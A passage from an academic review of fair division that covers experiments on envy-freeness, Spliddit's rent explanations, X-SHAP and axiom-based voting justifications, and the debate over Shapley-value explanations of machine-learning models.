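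The gap between envy-freeness and its weaker version is better established. Participants judged envy-free divisions significantly fairer than those that met only the weaker version in treatments 2, 3 and 5, and when they could swap, the difference reached 92% against 15%. Many participants did not see the weaker version as a close substitute, perhaps because a person who envies a bundle gets no benefit from imagining it without its best object.

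People generally prefer the strict conditions to the weak ones, but the order within each group changes with the question. They also did not consistently distinguish between the three weak conditions, although theorists treat these as different guarantees. The ranking that theorists derive by proof is therefore a poor guide to the ranking people perceive.

### What the question measures

The wording of the question had a larger effect than most of the differences between conditions. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report that when participants could see all bundles, they gave the answer that counted as fair 73% of the time when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31% of the time when asked whether they would swap.

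The two questions measure different judgements. A pirate may find his share acceptable and still choose a more valuable one when asked whether he would swap, just as a worker may consider her salary fair and still accept a better offer. A low rate of keeping therefore shows that people noticed a better bundle, but not necessarily that they considered their own unfair.

Han and colleagues report that learning about others' values also reduced the rate of perceived fairness, from 58% to 47% across the treatments in which participants saw all the bundles. Theories of envy-freeness and proportionality predict no such effect, because they assume that each person's judgement depends only on their own valuation.

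The clearest change was in envy-free divisions. Participants kept 92% of their envy-free bundles when they did not know the others' values, but only 65% when they did. In an envy-free division no other bundle is worth more to the participant, so those who swapped gained nothing by their own valuation and usually lost something. Some of them probably wanted to help another pirate, since Han and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of people made swaps that benefited someone else at their own expense. Being generous did not reduce their actual pay, which was $1 regardless of their answers.

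Part of the effect may have come from the tutorial. Participants who would later see others' values had to answer questions about how another pirate valued each bundle, which encouraged them to take that pirate's perspective. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having this information from the effect of practising with it.

Seeing what others received made less difference. Overall acceptance was 81% in treatment 2 and 69% in treatment 1, but only treatment 1 included the deliberately small bundles. For the three kinds of division that appeared in both treatments, Han and colleagues report acceptance rates of 80% when people saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw all of them, a difference that was not significant.

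The earlier study *Hide, Not Seek* (2022), by Hosseini, Kavner and three other researchers, hid only a few goods. A division is envy-free up to k hidden goods if withholding information about k of the goods keeps everyone from envying what they can see of another's bundle. Participants perceived such divisions as fairer than those that were envy-free up to one good. Both conditions set goods aside, but hiding a good actually removes it from the comparison, while under envy-freeness up to one good, an envious person must imagine it away. People may stop seeing a division as fair if they later find out what the others received.

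Hosseini and Khanna, and Han and colleagues, also gave these tasks to language models. On the questionnaire problems, people chose a division with the least possible inequality in 31% of their answers, while four models from 2024 did so in 6.5% to 8.5%. Two of those models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually chose an equal division when given a list of options, so their other answers may partly reflect difficulty in finding one. On the pirate problems, newer and older models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, but accepted divisions that met only weaker forms of envy-freeness less often.

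### Choosing between envy-free divisions

Even when envy-freeness is possible, a wide range of divisions may satisfy it. Suppose two flatmates share a rent of $1,000. Dana values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, while Eli values each at $500. Dana takes the large room for p dollars, and Eli takes the small one for 1,000 − p.

Dana does not envy Eli as long as

700 − p ≥ 300 − (1,000 − p), or p ≤ 700.

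Eli does not envy Dana as long as

500 − (1,000 − p) ≥ 500 − p, or p ≥ 500.

| Dana pays | Eli pays | Dana's gain | Eli's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | $200 | $0 |
| $600 | $400 | $100 | $100 |
| $700 | $300 | $0 | $200 |

Every price from $500 to $700 is envy-free, but at either end one flatmate gets the whole gain. Gal, Mash and colleagues (2016), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, recommend the maximin solution, the envy-free division that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. In this example, it sets the price at $600. They found that users of Spliddit, a website for dividing rent and goods, considered the maximin solution significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free one.

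As in Herreiner and Puppe's study, people in the rent study cared how well off the recipients were compared with one another. But every option in the rent study was envy-free, so it cannot show which criterion people would give up if envy-freeness conflicted with this concern.

People may also judge a division by the procedure that produced it. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin compared procedures in *An Empirical Evaluation of Fair-Division Algorithms* (2009) and *The Simpler, the Better* (2011) and found that elaborate algorithms satisfied people no more than simple ones. An elaborate algorithm can guarantee properties that taking turns cannot, but recipients may not notice or value them. But complexity alone does not put people off, since participants in Schneider and Krämer's experiment preferred adjusted Knaster to divide-and-choose.

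## How explanations are built from axioms

People who receive a share may not notice that the division is envy-free, or that it rewards each person's contribution, until someone points it out. Procaccia wants theorists to use axioms mainly to explain outcomes in this way. Researchers have built such explanations for divisions of rent and joint earnings, for elections, and for the predictions of machine-learning models.

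### A room-by-room account of the rent

Procaccia's main example is Spliddit, a website for dividing rent and goods. Flatmates enter how much each room is worth to them, and the website returns an envy-free assignment of rooms and prices. It then shows each flatmate a short text that goes through the rooms one at a time. In Procaccia's example, a tenant who received the master bedroom sees these values and prices written out in sentences.

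| Room | Worth to the tenant | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master bedroom (hers) | $535 | $290 | $245 |
| Basement | $64 | $554 | −$490 |
| 2nd floor | $401 | $156 | $245 |

No other room would have given her a larger gain, so she envies no one. She can check this with three subtractions, without knowing her flatmates' tastes or imagining a different flat.

The text shows that the arrangement is envy-free, but it doesn't explain why the website chose it over other envy-free arrangements. This tenant has reason to ask, because she would gain just as much from the 2nd floor at $156. Her rent is therefore the most she could pay for her room without envying the tenant on that floor. Spliddit chose the arrangement using the maximin solution, but to judge that reason she would need to compare her gain with the others'. In experiments on dividing goods, people usually gave such comparisons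 more weight than envy.

When there is no money to balance the shares, Spliddit instead explains that the division is envy-free up to one good. Participants in the pirate experiment judged such divisions much less fair than envy-free ones, so this premise is less likely to persuade people.

Procaccia believes the explanations make people more likely to accept a result, but he says his evidence is anecdotal. Spliddit had more than 124,000 users by April 2018. That shows demand for help with fair division, but people might have used the website just as much without the explanations.

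### Axioms that compare hypothetical cases

Envy-freeness concerns a single outcome, which makes it easy to use in an explanation. Procaccia contrasts it with the axioms theorists use for elections in which voters rank the candidates. Three of these axioms follow.

- **Condorcet consistency.** If a majority prefers one candidate to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons, that candidate wins.
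- **Monotonicity.** If the winner moves up in some voters' rankings and nothing else changes, the winner still wins.
- **Consistency.** If two groups of voters would each elect the same candidate, they also elect that candidate when they vote together.

Condorcet consistency explains a result well, but only when one candidate beats every other in head-to-head votes. Monotonicity and consistency cannot justify the result of any single election by themselves, because they relate it to the results of elections that never took place.

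Procaccia ran into this problem with RoboVote, a voting website he helped launch. The site explained a result by estimating how many pairs of alternatives the average voter had ranked wrongly, then giving a guarantee about the winner's position in the correct ranking. Some users, including people choosing which conference papers should win awards, wrote to ask for more explanation. When the winner beat every rival head to head, the team could point to that. Otherwise, they could only point out that several simple voting rules gave the same result.

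Additivity has the same structure as consistency, with two games instead of two groups of voters. The separate games exist only in the argument, but someone can construct them and show them to a player one at a time.

### How X-SHAP explains a Shapley value

Spliddit can also divide a shared taxi fare by the Shapley value, but it gives every user the same general text about the rule's merits. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, propose a method called X-SHAP that writes an explanation for the particular game. It splits the game into sub-games that are easy to explain, which means that they meet two conditions:

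- All players who are not null players are interchangeable.
- The game involves only gains or only losses. In a game of gains, two separate groups never earn less by joining together. In a game of losses, they never lose less.

In such a game, the null players get nothing and the others share the total equally. X-SHAP finds the sub-games as follows.

1. Start a running total of zero for every coalition.
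2. Go through the coalitions from the smallest to the largest.
3. If a coalition's worth differs from its running total, create a sub-game. In it, this coalition and every larger one that contains it earn the difference, and all other coalitions earn nothing.
4. Add the sub-game to the running totals and continue.
5. For each sub-game, write a few sentences that name the players who add nothing, name those who contribute equally, and state the division.
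6. Show that the sub-games add up to the original game and that their divisions add up to the Shapley value.

This decomposition comes from the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms, so the explanation is that proof applied to one case.

Nizri and colleagues use a $12 version of the glove market to illustrate how hard it can be to explain a Shapley value. Rita owns the only right glove, and Leo and Lena each own a left glove. The Shapley value gives Rita $8 and the others $2 each, which may look unfair because her glove, like theirs, is worthless by itself. No one earns anything alone, so X-SHAP creates its first sub-game when it reaches the pairs.

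| Coalition | Worth | Running total so far | Sub-game created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita and Leo | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Rita and Lena | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Leo and Lena | 0 | 0 | None |
| All three | 12 | 24 | −12 |

The divisions of the three sub-games add up to the Shapley value.

| Sub-game | Rita | Leo | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12, needs Rita and Leo | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| +12, needs Rita and Lena | 6 | 0 | 6 |
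| −12, needs all three | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In the explanation of the first sub-game, Lena contributes nothing and Rita and Leo always contribute the same amount, so the fair division gives Rita and Leo $6 each and Lena nothing.

Many people would object to this step, since most impartial dividers gave null players something. A listener who divides every game as the average divider did in de Clippel and Rozen's Quiz treatment, with a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value and 63% on equal division, would give Lena $2.52 in the first sub-game and Leo the same in the second. She can accept every other step, add up her three divisions, and arrive at $5.48 for Rita and $3.26 each for Leo and Lena. The decomposition supports her rule as well as it supports the Shapley value, because only the null player axiom distinguishes the two.

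### Why a negative sub-game is unavoidable

The first two sub-games include the sale of two pairs of gloves, but Rita has only one right glove, so the third sub-game subtracts the extra $12. Nizri and colleagues prove that any other set of easy-to-explain sub-games would also need such a correction.

Suppose a set had no negative sub-games. Rita and Leo earn $12 together, so some of the sub-games must pay that pair a total of $12. Adding Lena cannot reduce what a group earns in a game of gains, so these sub-games also pay the trio at least $12. The trio earns only $12 in total, so every other sub-game pays it nothing. But Rita and Lena must also earn $12 together, and any sub-game that pays them also pays the trio. At least one sub-game must therefore pay both pairs.

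Leo and Lena earn nothing together in that sub-game, because they earn nothing together in the original game and there are no losses to cancel a gain. Lena can therefore earn money with Rita but not with Leo, so Rita and Leo are not interchangeable. Neither is a null player either, so the sub-game is not easy to explain.

The division is also most open to argument in the negative sub-game. X-SHAP charges each player $4 because all three are interchangeable there. A listener might reply that the extra $12 arises because there are too many left gloves, so Leo and Lena should pay it back. If they paid $6 each, Rita would end up with $12 and they would get nothing, which is the only division in the core. Symmetry rules this out within the sub-game, but the listener may not see why the $12 charge should be divided using a sub-game that leaves out the scarcity of right gloves.

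X-SHAP describes a negative sub-game as a tax. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that mixing gains and losses in one explanation may confuse people, but participants who saw X-SHAP's explanations rated the Shapley value as fairer than those who saw none.

Explanations can also get too long, because there can be one sub-game for every coalition, which means up to 7 for three players, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Nizri and colleagues suggest showing each player only the sub-games in which that player gets a non-zero amount, or adding sub-games until the player is convinced. The first suggestion would shorten the explanation but hide the sub-games in which the player gets nothing because they add nothing, so a player who accepted the shortened version would not have accepted the whole argument.

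### Chains of axioms in voting

Cailloux and Endriss applied the same strategy to elections in 2016. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the Borda rule. With three candidates, this rule gives a candidate 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and the third ranks them c, b, a. Candidate a wins with 4 points, against 3 for b and 2 for c, but an explanation from axioms accounts for the win without using points.

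1. If the first voter voted alone, a would win, because everyone voting would have put a first.
2. If only the second and third voters voted, all the candidates would tie, because the two rankings are exact opposites and cancel out.
3. Candidate a is the only one among the winners in both groups, so a must win when the groups vote together.

The last step uses a version of consistency that allows for ties. As in X-SHAP, the listener sees simple hypothetical cases and a rule for combining them.

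Procaccia doubted that people could follow the explanations from Cailloux and Endriss's method. Peters and colleagues prove that the Borda result can always be explained in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of candidates, and that for almost every election the number of steps cannot grow more slowly. With ten times as many candidates, an explanation may need about a hundred times as many steps.

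*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) extends the approach beyond the Borda rule. It defines a justification as a set of axioms that the audience accepts, together with a derivation of the result from particular applications of those axioms. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms in the set. Boixel and Endriss prove that one set of axioms can then never justify two different results for the same election, although different sets can.

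Researchers tested a program that searches for justifications on all 216 possible elections with three voters and three candidates. In 204 of these, one candidate beat both others head to head. The program could justify that candidate's victory in 168 of the 204 without using Condorcet consistency, the axiom that such a candidate must win.

In 18 elections, the program found no justification for the two-candidate tie that the Borda rule declares. It could use only elections among the three actual voters, whereas Cailloux and Endriss's method can add imaginary voters and explain every Borda result. How far an audience accepts arguments about hypothetical cases can therefore affect which results anyone can justify to it.

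*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) examines what happens when different people hear different explanations. It assumes that people accept a decision if it obeys the axiom they care about. Some people care only about the result in the case at hand, while others care about the rule, including what it would have done in other cases.

Suppose a committee elects the candidate who beats all others head to head, if there is one, and otherwise uses the Borda rule. When no such candidate exists, the chair might tell a supporter of the Borda rule that the committee used it. This does no harm if the supporter only wants the Borda winner to win this time, but it misleads a supporter who wants the committee to use the Borda rule in every election.

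The same thing could happen to the three musicians in the opening example. A mediator could present their Shapley value to one musician as a reward for contributions and to another as a compromise between equal division and the nucleolus. Both descriptions fit this case, but they imply different divisions in other games, so at least one musician would be misled about how the mediator would divide the next payment.

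### Features as players

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known use of the Shapley value in explanations. SHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The players are the model's input features, such as an applicant's income, rather than people. The gain to be divided is the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The worth of a coalition of features is how far the expected prediction moves from that average when only those features are known.

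Suppose a lender's model starts from 300 points, adds 2 points for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 5 points for each missed payment. The average applicant earns $50,000, has missed two payments and scores 390. An applicant who earns $70,000 and has missed four payments scores 420. If the two features are independent, SHAP assigns +40 points to income and −10 to missed payments, which add up to the 30-point difference between the two scores.

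Efficiency and symmetry work as before, with credits in place of payments. The other two axioms have these meanings for features.

- **Null player.** A feature that never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known, gets no credit.
- **Additivity.** If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those models.

Additivity has a more concrete meaning when explaining a model than when dividing money. Many models average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, so each separate game corresponds to an actual tree in the model.

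The four axioms are still the usual argument for using Shapley values to explain models. *TopoSHAP* (2026) gives them as the reason researchers adopted the method. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem leaves out symmetry, which they considered redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that it is not. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order, and credits each with what it adds, meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. But if the model multiplies three features that all equal 1, this fixed-order method can give almost all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

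### When a feature counts as a null player

Players can stay out of a glove market, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so researchers have to decide what the model would predict without that feature. Their decision determines which features are null players.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y. The model predicts y² and never uses x. Almost everyone in the data has x = 1. Half of them have y = 1 and the other half have y = 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. A very rare person has x = 5 and y = 5, so the model predicts 25 for them.

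The *conditional* approach averages the predictions for people who share the known features. Only the rare person has x = 5, so anyone who knows x also knows y, and the expected prediction rises to 25. The *interventional* approach keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others from the whole dataset, even if the resulting combination never occurs.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
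| Expected prediction, nothing known | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only x known | 25 | 2.5 |
| Only y known | 25 | 25 |
| Both known | 25 | 25 |
| Credit to x | 11.25 | 0 |
| Credit to y | 11.25 | 22.5 |

Under the conditional approach, x gets half the credit although the model ignores it. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because x adds information about y to the game. But a lender who sees that credit might wrongly conclude that the model uses x. For a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional approach credited seven of the ten features even though the model did not use them.

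In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that neither approach is satisfactory. The interventional approach gives x no credit, but it tests the model on impossible inputs. For example, if the features are a room's length, width and area, it may use the model's prediction for a room that measures 2 metres by 3 but has an area of 50 square metres. The model's training data contains no such rooms, yet its predictions for them affect the explanation. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs.

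The conditional approach also has a problem with features that duplicate each other. Suppose a prediction exceeds the average by 12 points, but only when both A and B are known. Each gets 6 points of credit. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. A with either B or C produces the 12 points, while B and C without A produce nothing. This is the glove market again, with A as the right glove, so A now gets 8 points and B and C get 2 each.

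In the market, Lena's arrival strengthens Rita's bargaining position, which is a reason to pay her more. But copying a column of data does not change how the prediction depends on A and B. If B were an applicant's ethnicity, an auditor who included the copy would see B's credit fall from 6 points to 2.

### The dispute over additivity

Kumar and colleagues also question additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the null player axiom. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity suits a model that adds up the effects of its features, like the lender's. Without additivity, a rule that gives nothing to the null players and divides everything equally among the rest would also satisfy the remaining axioms. In the lender's model, that rule would credit income and missed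 payments with +15 points each, although the missed payments lowered the score.

One objection is that Shapley values are uninformative for models that multiply features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. If their values are 10 and 2, the prediction is 20. Knowing only one of the values leaves the expected prediction at zero, so the features split the credit equally, 10 each, although one value is five times the other.

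This example is weaker evidence against additivity than it seems. The two features are interchangeable in the game, so symmetry and efficiency require equal credit even without additivity. Equal credit is also defensible, since neither feature affects the expected prediction without the other. The problem is instead that a single number per feature cannot describe how features work together.

Kumar and colleagues add that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not correspond to any real case or to the alternative the person has in mind. People also can't tell from a credit what to change. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 with a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, and SHAP gives x a credit of +2. That credit might encourage the person to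 raise x, but any change would lower the score.

### Replies and later criticism

Sundararajan and Najmi had already proposed one remedy for the missing features. Their method, Baseline Shapley, gives a missing feature its value from a single reference case that the user chooses. A feature the model ignores always gets zero credit, and when two models are added together, each feature's credits are added too. They prove that only this method satisfies the standard axioms together with two more, one about units of measurement and one about increasing a feature's value. The reference case can also match the question a person is asking. For example, a rejected loan applicant could compare herself with someone of the same age who got the loan, so that age gets no credit. But the user has to justify the choice of reference case.

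Other researchers still defend Shapley values by their axioms. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call the axioms "well-motivated" and extend the method to systems that learn by trial and error. They also state that the null player axiom follows from efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity plus a scaling condition). This is incorrect, because equal division satisfies those three axioms and still gives null players a share, so the null player axiom needs its own justification.

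*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a feature irrelevant to a prediction gets credit while a relevant one gets none. The null player axiom does not prevent this, because it covers only features that add nothing to any coalition, or set of features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the cause is the use of all coalitions, including some that should not count. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly says it is unclear why axioms about feature importance should refer to every smaller model that omits some features.

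The dispute has moved towards making the choices behind explanations explicit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of assigning credit to features relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers, so researchers should report how they treated missing features and what they compared the prediction with.

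### What the listener has to accept

The table lists the main premises of each method and the evidence on whether people accept them. Entries that begin with "In doubt" mark steps that conflict with what people did in experiments.

| Method | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spliddit (rent) | An arrangement is fair if no one prefers another's room at its price | In doubt: people dividing goods usually preferred equal payoffs to freedom from envy |
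| X-SHAP | Interchangeable players get equal amounts | Supported by most experiments |
| X-SHAP | A player who adds nothing gets nothing | In doubt: most impartial dividers and many bargainers paid null players |
| X-SHAP | The divisions of the sub-games add up to the division of the whole | In doubt for individuals, though often close for averages |
| X-SHAP | Interchangeable players share a negative amount equally | Not tested in the experiments on dividing gains |
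| Voting chains | Opposite rankings cancel out, and groups that agree on a winner keep that winner when they merge | Not tested in experiments on division or bargaining |
| SHAP | A feature that adds nothing gets no credit | Payments to human null players are not direct evidence |
| SHAP | Credits add up when models do | Choices about money are not direct evidence |
| SHAP | The chosen way of filling in missing features is the right one | Disputed on mathematical grounds |

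The doubts about X-SHAP concern two steps it repeats. Every sub-game that does not need all the players has a null player, and every explanation ends with a sum.

### Generosity to people and credit to features

A person who gives a null player $10 may be showing kindness or rewarding that player for taking part. Neither reason applies to a model's features, and an explanation that attributed a loan decision to a feature the model ignored would be wrong. The experiments therefore cast doubt on the null player axiom as a principle for paying people, but not as a principle for describing models.

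Writers on machine learning sometimes blur this difference. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, calls the null player axiom a "minimal fairness condition". When applied to features, the axiom is better understood as a condition of accuracy.

In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that needs far fewer calculations than SHAP, which requires the worth of every coalition. They started from two rules for dividing money. One pays each player what they earn alone, the other pays each player what they add by joining everyone else, and both then divide the remainder equally. Null players, who add nothing to any coalition, usually get part of the remainder. Hiraki and colleagues considered this undesirable for features and changed the method to give null players nothing. They kept the null player axiom and replaced additivity with other conditions,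 whereas the average impartial divider in de Clippel and Rozen's experiment did roughly the opposite.

Their repair, ESENSC, gives no credit to any feature that has no effect either alone or when added last, even if it has an effect when added somewhere in between. In the example with the copied feature, it gives all 12 points to A and nothing to B or C, although the prediction depends on having one of them. Hiraki and colleagues explain that they accept such zeros to save computation, not as a matter of principle.

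The experiments may still reveal something about how people read explanations of models. D'Eon and Larson's participants paid much more attention to what players earned alone than to what they earned in pairs. A person reading SHAP credits might make the same mistake and assume each number shows what a feature does by itself.

Lundberg and Lee used a case in which that assumption fails. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Either symptom alone raises the score by 5, but when a patient has both, SHAP credits each with only 1, because adding the second symptom lowers the score by 3. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for such a patient's score. They asked 52 others to divide the credit for a $5 prize that three men had won based on the highest score among them. The men had answered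 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

In both tasks, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This suggests that people can take combined effects into account when a problem is small and the question is about credit instead of pay. But Lundberg and Lee compared the methods with the most common answer in each task, so their comparison does not show how many people gave the third man a share.

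## Trials of explanations on people

An explanation can work in one way and fail in another, so we need to separate four effects when judging whether it works. For example, a tenant may follow every step of the argument for her rent and still think the rent unfair, while her flatmate may think it fair without having read the argument.

- **Understanding.** The listener can work out what a rule does, or tell which properties it has.
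- **Agreement.** The listener judges the result fair.
- **Acceptance.** The listener goes along with the result even though they could contest it or walk away.
- **Changed behaviour.** The listener acts differently afterwards, for instance by reporting their tastes honestly or by dividing money according to the rule.

*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey of methods for explaining collective decisions, reports that axiom-based explanations increased participants' satisfaction, the outcome closest to agreement, in trials on ranked-choice voting and the Shapley value. The Shapley value trial is especially useful here because experimenters have also studied how people divide the same kind of gain themselves.

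### The X-SHAP trial

Nizri and colleagues recruited 630 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test X-SHAP, which explains a Shapley value by splitting the game into sub-games that seem easy to divide. Participants saw what three players could earn alone and together, with the Shapley value as a proposed division. They then rated their agreement that the division was fair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Each person rated two games, each with a different kind of explanation, and every combination of game and explanation received 35 ratings.

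| Game | a, b and c earn alone | a and b | a and c | b and c | All three | Shapley value | Largest gap from an equal share, as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 200, 100 | 400 | 600 | 600 | 800 | 250, 250, 300 | 4% |
| 2 | 0, 100, 200 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 700 | 200, 200, 300 | 10% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 200, 150, 150 | 7% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 200, 50, 50 | 33% |
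| 5 | 100, 200, 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50, 100, 200 | 24% |
| 6 | 300, 0, 500 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 250, 150, 200 | 8% |

There were six kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| X-SHAP | The sub-games, the division of each, and a few sentences on why each division is fair |
| X-SHAP without words | The same sub-games and divisions |
| Other sub-games | One sub-game for each coalition, in which only that exact coalition earns anything |
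| Largest contribution | A text about the most that each player ever adds |
| General text | Spliddit's standard description of the Shapley value |
| None | Only the game and the proposed division |

The full X-SHAP explanation received an average rating of 5.32. In every game, both the full version and the version without words received higher average ratings than the other four conditions. Over all the games, the full version's lead over each of those four was statistically significant, but its rating did not differ significantly from that of the version without words.

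*Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation* (Nizri, Hazon and Azaria, 2022), a shorter report, gives an average rating of 4.4 (just above neutral) for the general text and 5.3 (moderate agreement) for X-SHAP. The two reports probably share data, since both have 35 ratings for each explanation in each game.

The condition with other sub-games helps show why. Game 4 is a $300 version of the glove market, in which player a owns the only right glove. X-SHAP's sub-game for a and b gives them $150 each and gives c nothing. In the alternative sub-game, a and b earn $300 as a pair, but all three together earn nothing, so adding c loses the $300. Under the Shapley value, a and b then receive $50 each and c pays $100.

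| Sub-game | X-SHAP (a, b, c) | Alternative (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 150, 150, 0 | 50, 50, −100 |
| a and c | 150, 0, 150 | 50, −100, 50 |
| All three | −100, −100, −100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Sum | 200, 50, 50 | 200, 50, 50 |

Both sets add up to the same division, so additivity supports them equally well. X-SHAP's higher ratings therefore suggest that participants cared whether each part looked fair as well as whether the sum was correct, which is how an explanation from axioms should work. But X-SHAP's parts are also easier to read, and the trial cannot separate the effect of readability from that of perceived fairness.

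The sentences about who contributes nothing and who contributes equally made no detectable difference. Participants may have already seen these facts in the tables or skipped the text.

X-SHAP's ratings were lower in games 4 to 6 than in games 1 to 3. Nizri and colleagues suggest that negative sub-games confused people, and they write that games 1 to 3 involve only positive ones. But their procedure also produces a negative sub-game in game 1. The earlier sub-games add up to $1,100 when all three players are present, but the trio earns only $800, so X-SHAP has to subtract $300.

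Distance from equal division may explain part of the pattern, because the Shapley value is furthest from equal shares in games 4 and 5. It does not explain game 6, which had the lowest average for X-SHAP although its Shapley value is fairly close to equal shares. In that game, c earns $500 alone but only $100 with a. Nizri and colleagues think that a mixture of gains and losses from cooperation makes the game less intuitive.

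### What the trial did not ask

None of the six games has a null player, and the Shapley value gives everyone something in all of them. So participants in the main trial never had to approve a final division that left someone with nothing, a result most impartial dividers avoid. The null player axiom appeared only in the sub-games.

In some games, there was also little disagreement for an explanation to resolve. A divider who used the average weights from de Clippel and Rozen's Quiz treatment would choose about $260, $260 and $279 in game 1, close to the Shapley value of $250, $250 and $300. In game 4, the same divider would choose about $137, $82 and $82, far from the Shapley value of $200, $50 and $50, which makes game 4 a much harder test of persuasion.

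Nizri and colleagues did not ask participants to divide money themselves, so the trial does not show how X-SHAP affects people known to break the axioms. Many of the raters probably would have broken them. D'Eon and Larson recruited from the same website, and their participants rarely gave a null player nothing. If the two groups were similar, many people who would pay a null player still rated divisions derived from the null player axiom as fair.

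The raters also had no stake in the result. When people judge their own pay, self-interest can outweigh an argument they would otherwise find convincing. In an Amazon Mechanical Turk experiment by d'Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019), workers who transcribed audio together could tell fair divisions of pay from unfair ones, but their judgements were biased. A musician who receives $200 of the $900 may be harder to persuade than an outsider given the same explanation.

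### The pilot and its missing options

Before the main trial, Nizri and colleagues tested whether people consider the divisions of the sub-games fair. They showed each of 120 people a game with at least one null player and one proposed division, with 30 people for each combination of game and division. Half saw the Shapley value, which gives null players nothing, and half saw its reverse, which gives them everything.

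| Who earns the money | Division between a, b and c | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| c alone earns $100 | 0, 0, 100 | 5.76 |
| c alone earns $100 | 50, 50, 0 | 2.5 |
| a and b together earn $300 | 150, 150, 0 | 5.83 |
| a and b together earn $300 | 0, 0, 300 | 2.13 |

Nizri and colleagues concluded that people see the Shapley value as fair in such games, and they treated these ratings as roughly the highest and lowest that any explanation could achieve. But almost any theory of fairness would favour paying the people who earned the money over paying only those who did not. The pilot did not test equal division, or a division such as $130, $130 and $40 that gives the null player a small share. Either might have received a higher rating than the Shapley value.

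This is a serious possibility, because most of the impartial dividers in De Clippel and Rozen's game 1 gave the null player something, and that game has the same structure as the $300 game in the pilot.

Still, the pilot's ratings conflict with any claim that most people think it wrong to leave a null player with nothing. The average rating was 5.83 on a seven-point scale, which is high even without a comparison. Participants apparently thought this division was fair, although most people in a similar position do not choose it.

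### Rating a division and choosing one

These findings are compatible because a person can choose only one division but can rate several as fair. Suppose a woman would give a fairness rating of 6 to paying the null player nothing, 7 to paying them $40, and 5 to equal division. If she divides the money herself, she pays the null player $40 and violates the axiom. If she sees only the Shapley value, which pays the null player nothing, she gives it a 6, even though her preferences haven't changed.

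The tasks also differ in who is responsible for the result. A divider enters a zero next to someone's name, while a rater only approves a zero that someone else has proposed. Chessa and colleagues suspected that people feel uncomfortable entering zero, which would lower the number of dividers who follow the axiom without affecting the ratings. A similar change in the question had a large effect in the pirate experiment, where people often called a share acceptable but far less often kept it when they could swap.

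The description of the players may matter too. De Clippel and Rozen's dividers were paying real people in the same session, while the pilot called the players "entities" and their earnings "revenues", which gives readers little reason to be kind.

If people rate several divisions as fair, X-SHAP's success may be enough for a mediator who only needs the parties to consider the result reasonable, but it will not settle a dispute in which each side considers its own proposal reasonable. For example, the owner of a left glove in game 4 might agree that $50 is a fair payment and still hold out for $80, which he also thinks is fair.

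Nizri and colleagues always explained the Shapley value, so their trial did not test whether an equally neat argument for another division would have worked as well. An experimenter could use the same sub-games to explain a rule that gives null players a share, and show that explanation to half the participants. If they rated it as highly as X-SHAP's explanation, most of the persuasive effect would come from the format.

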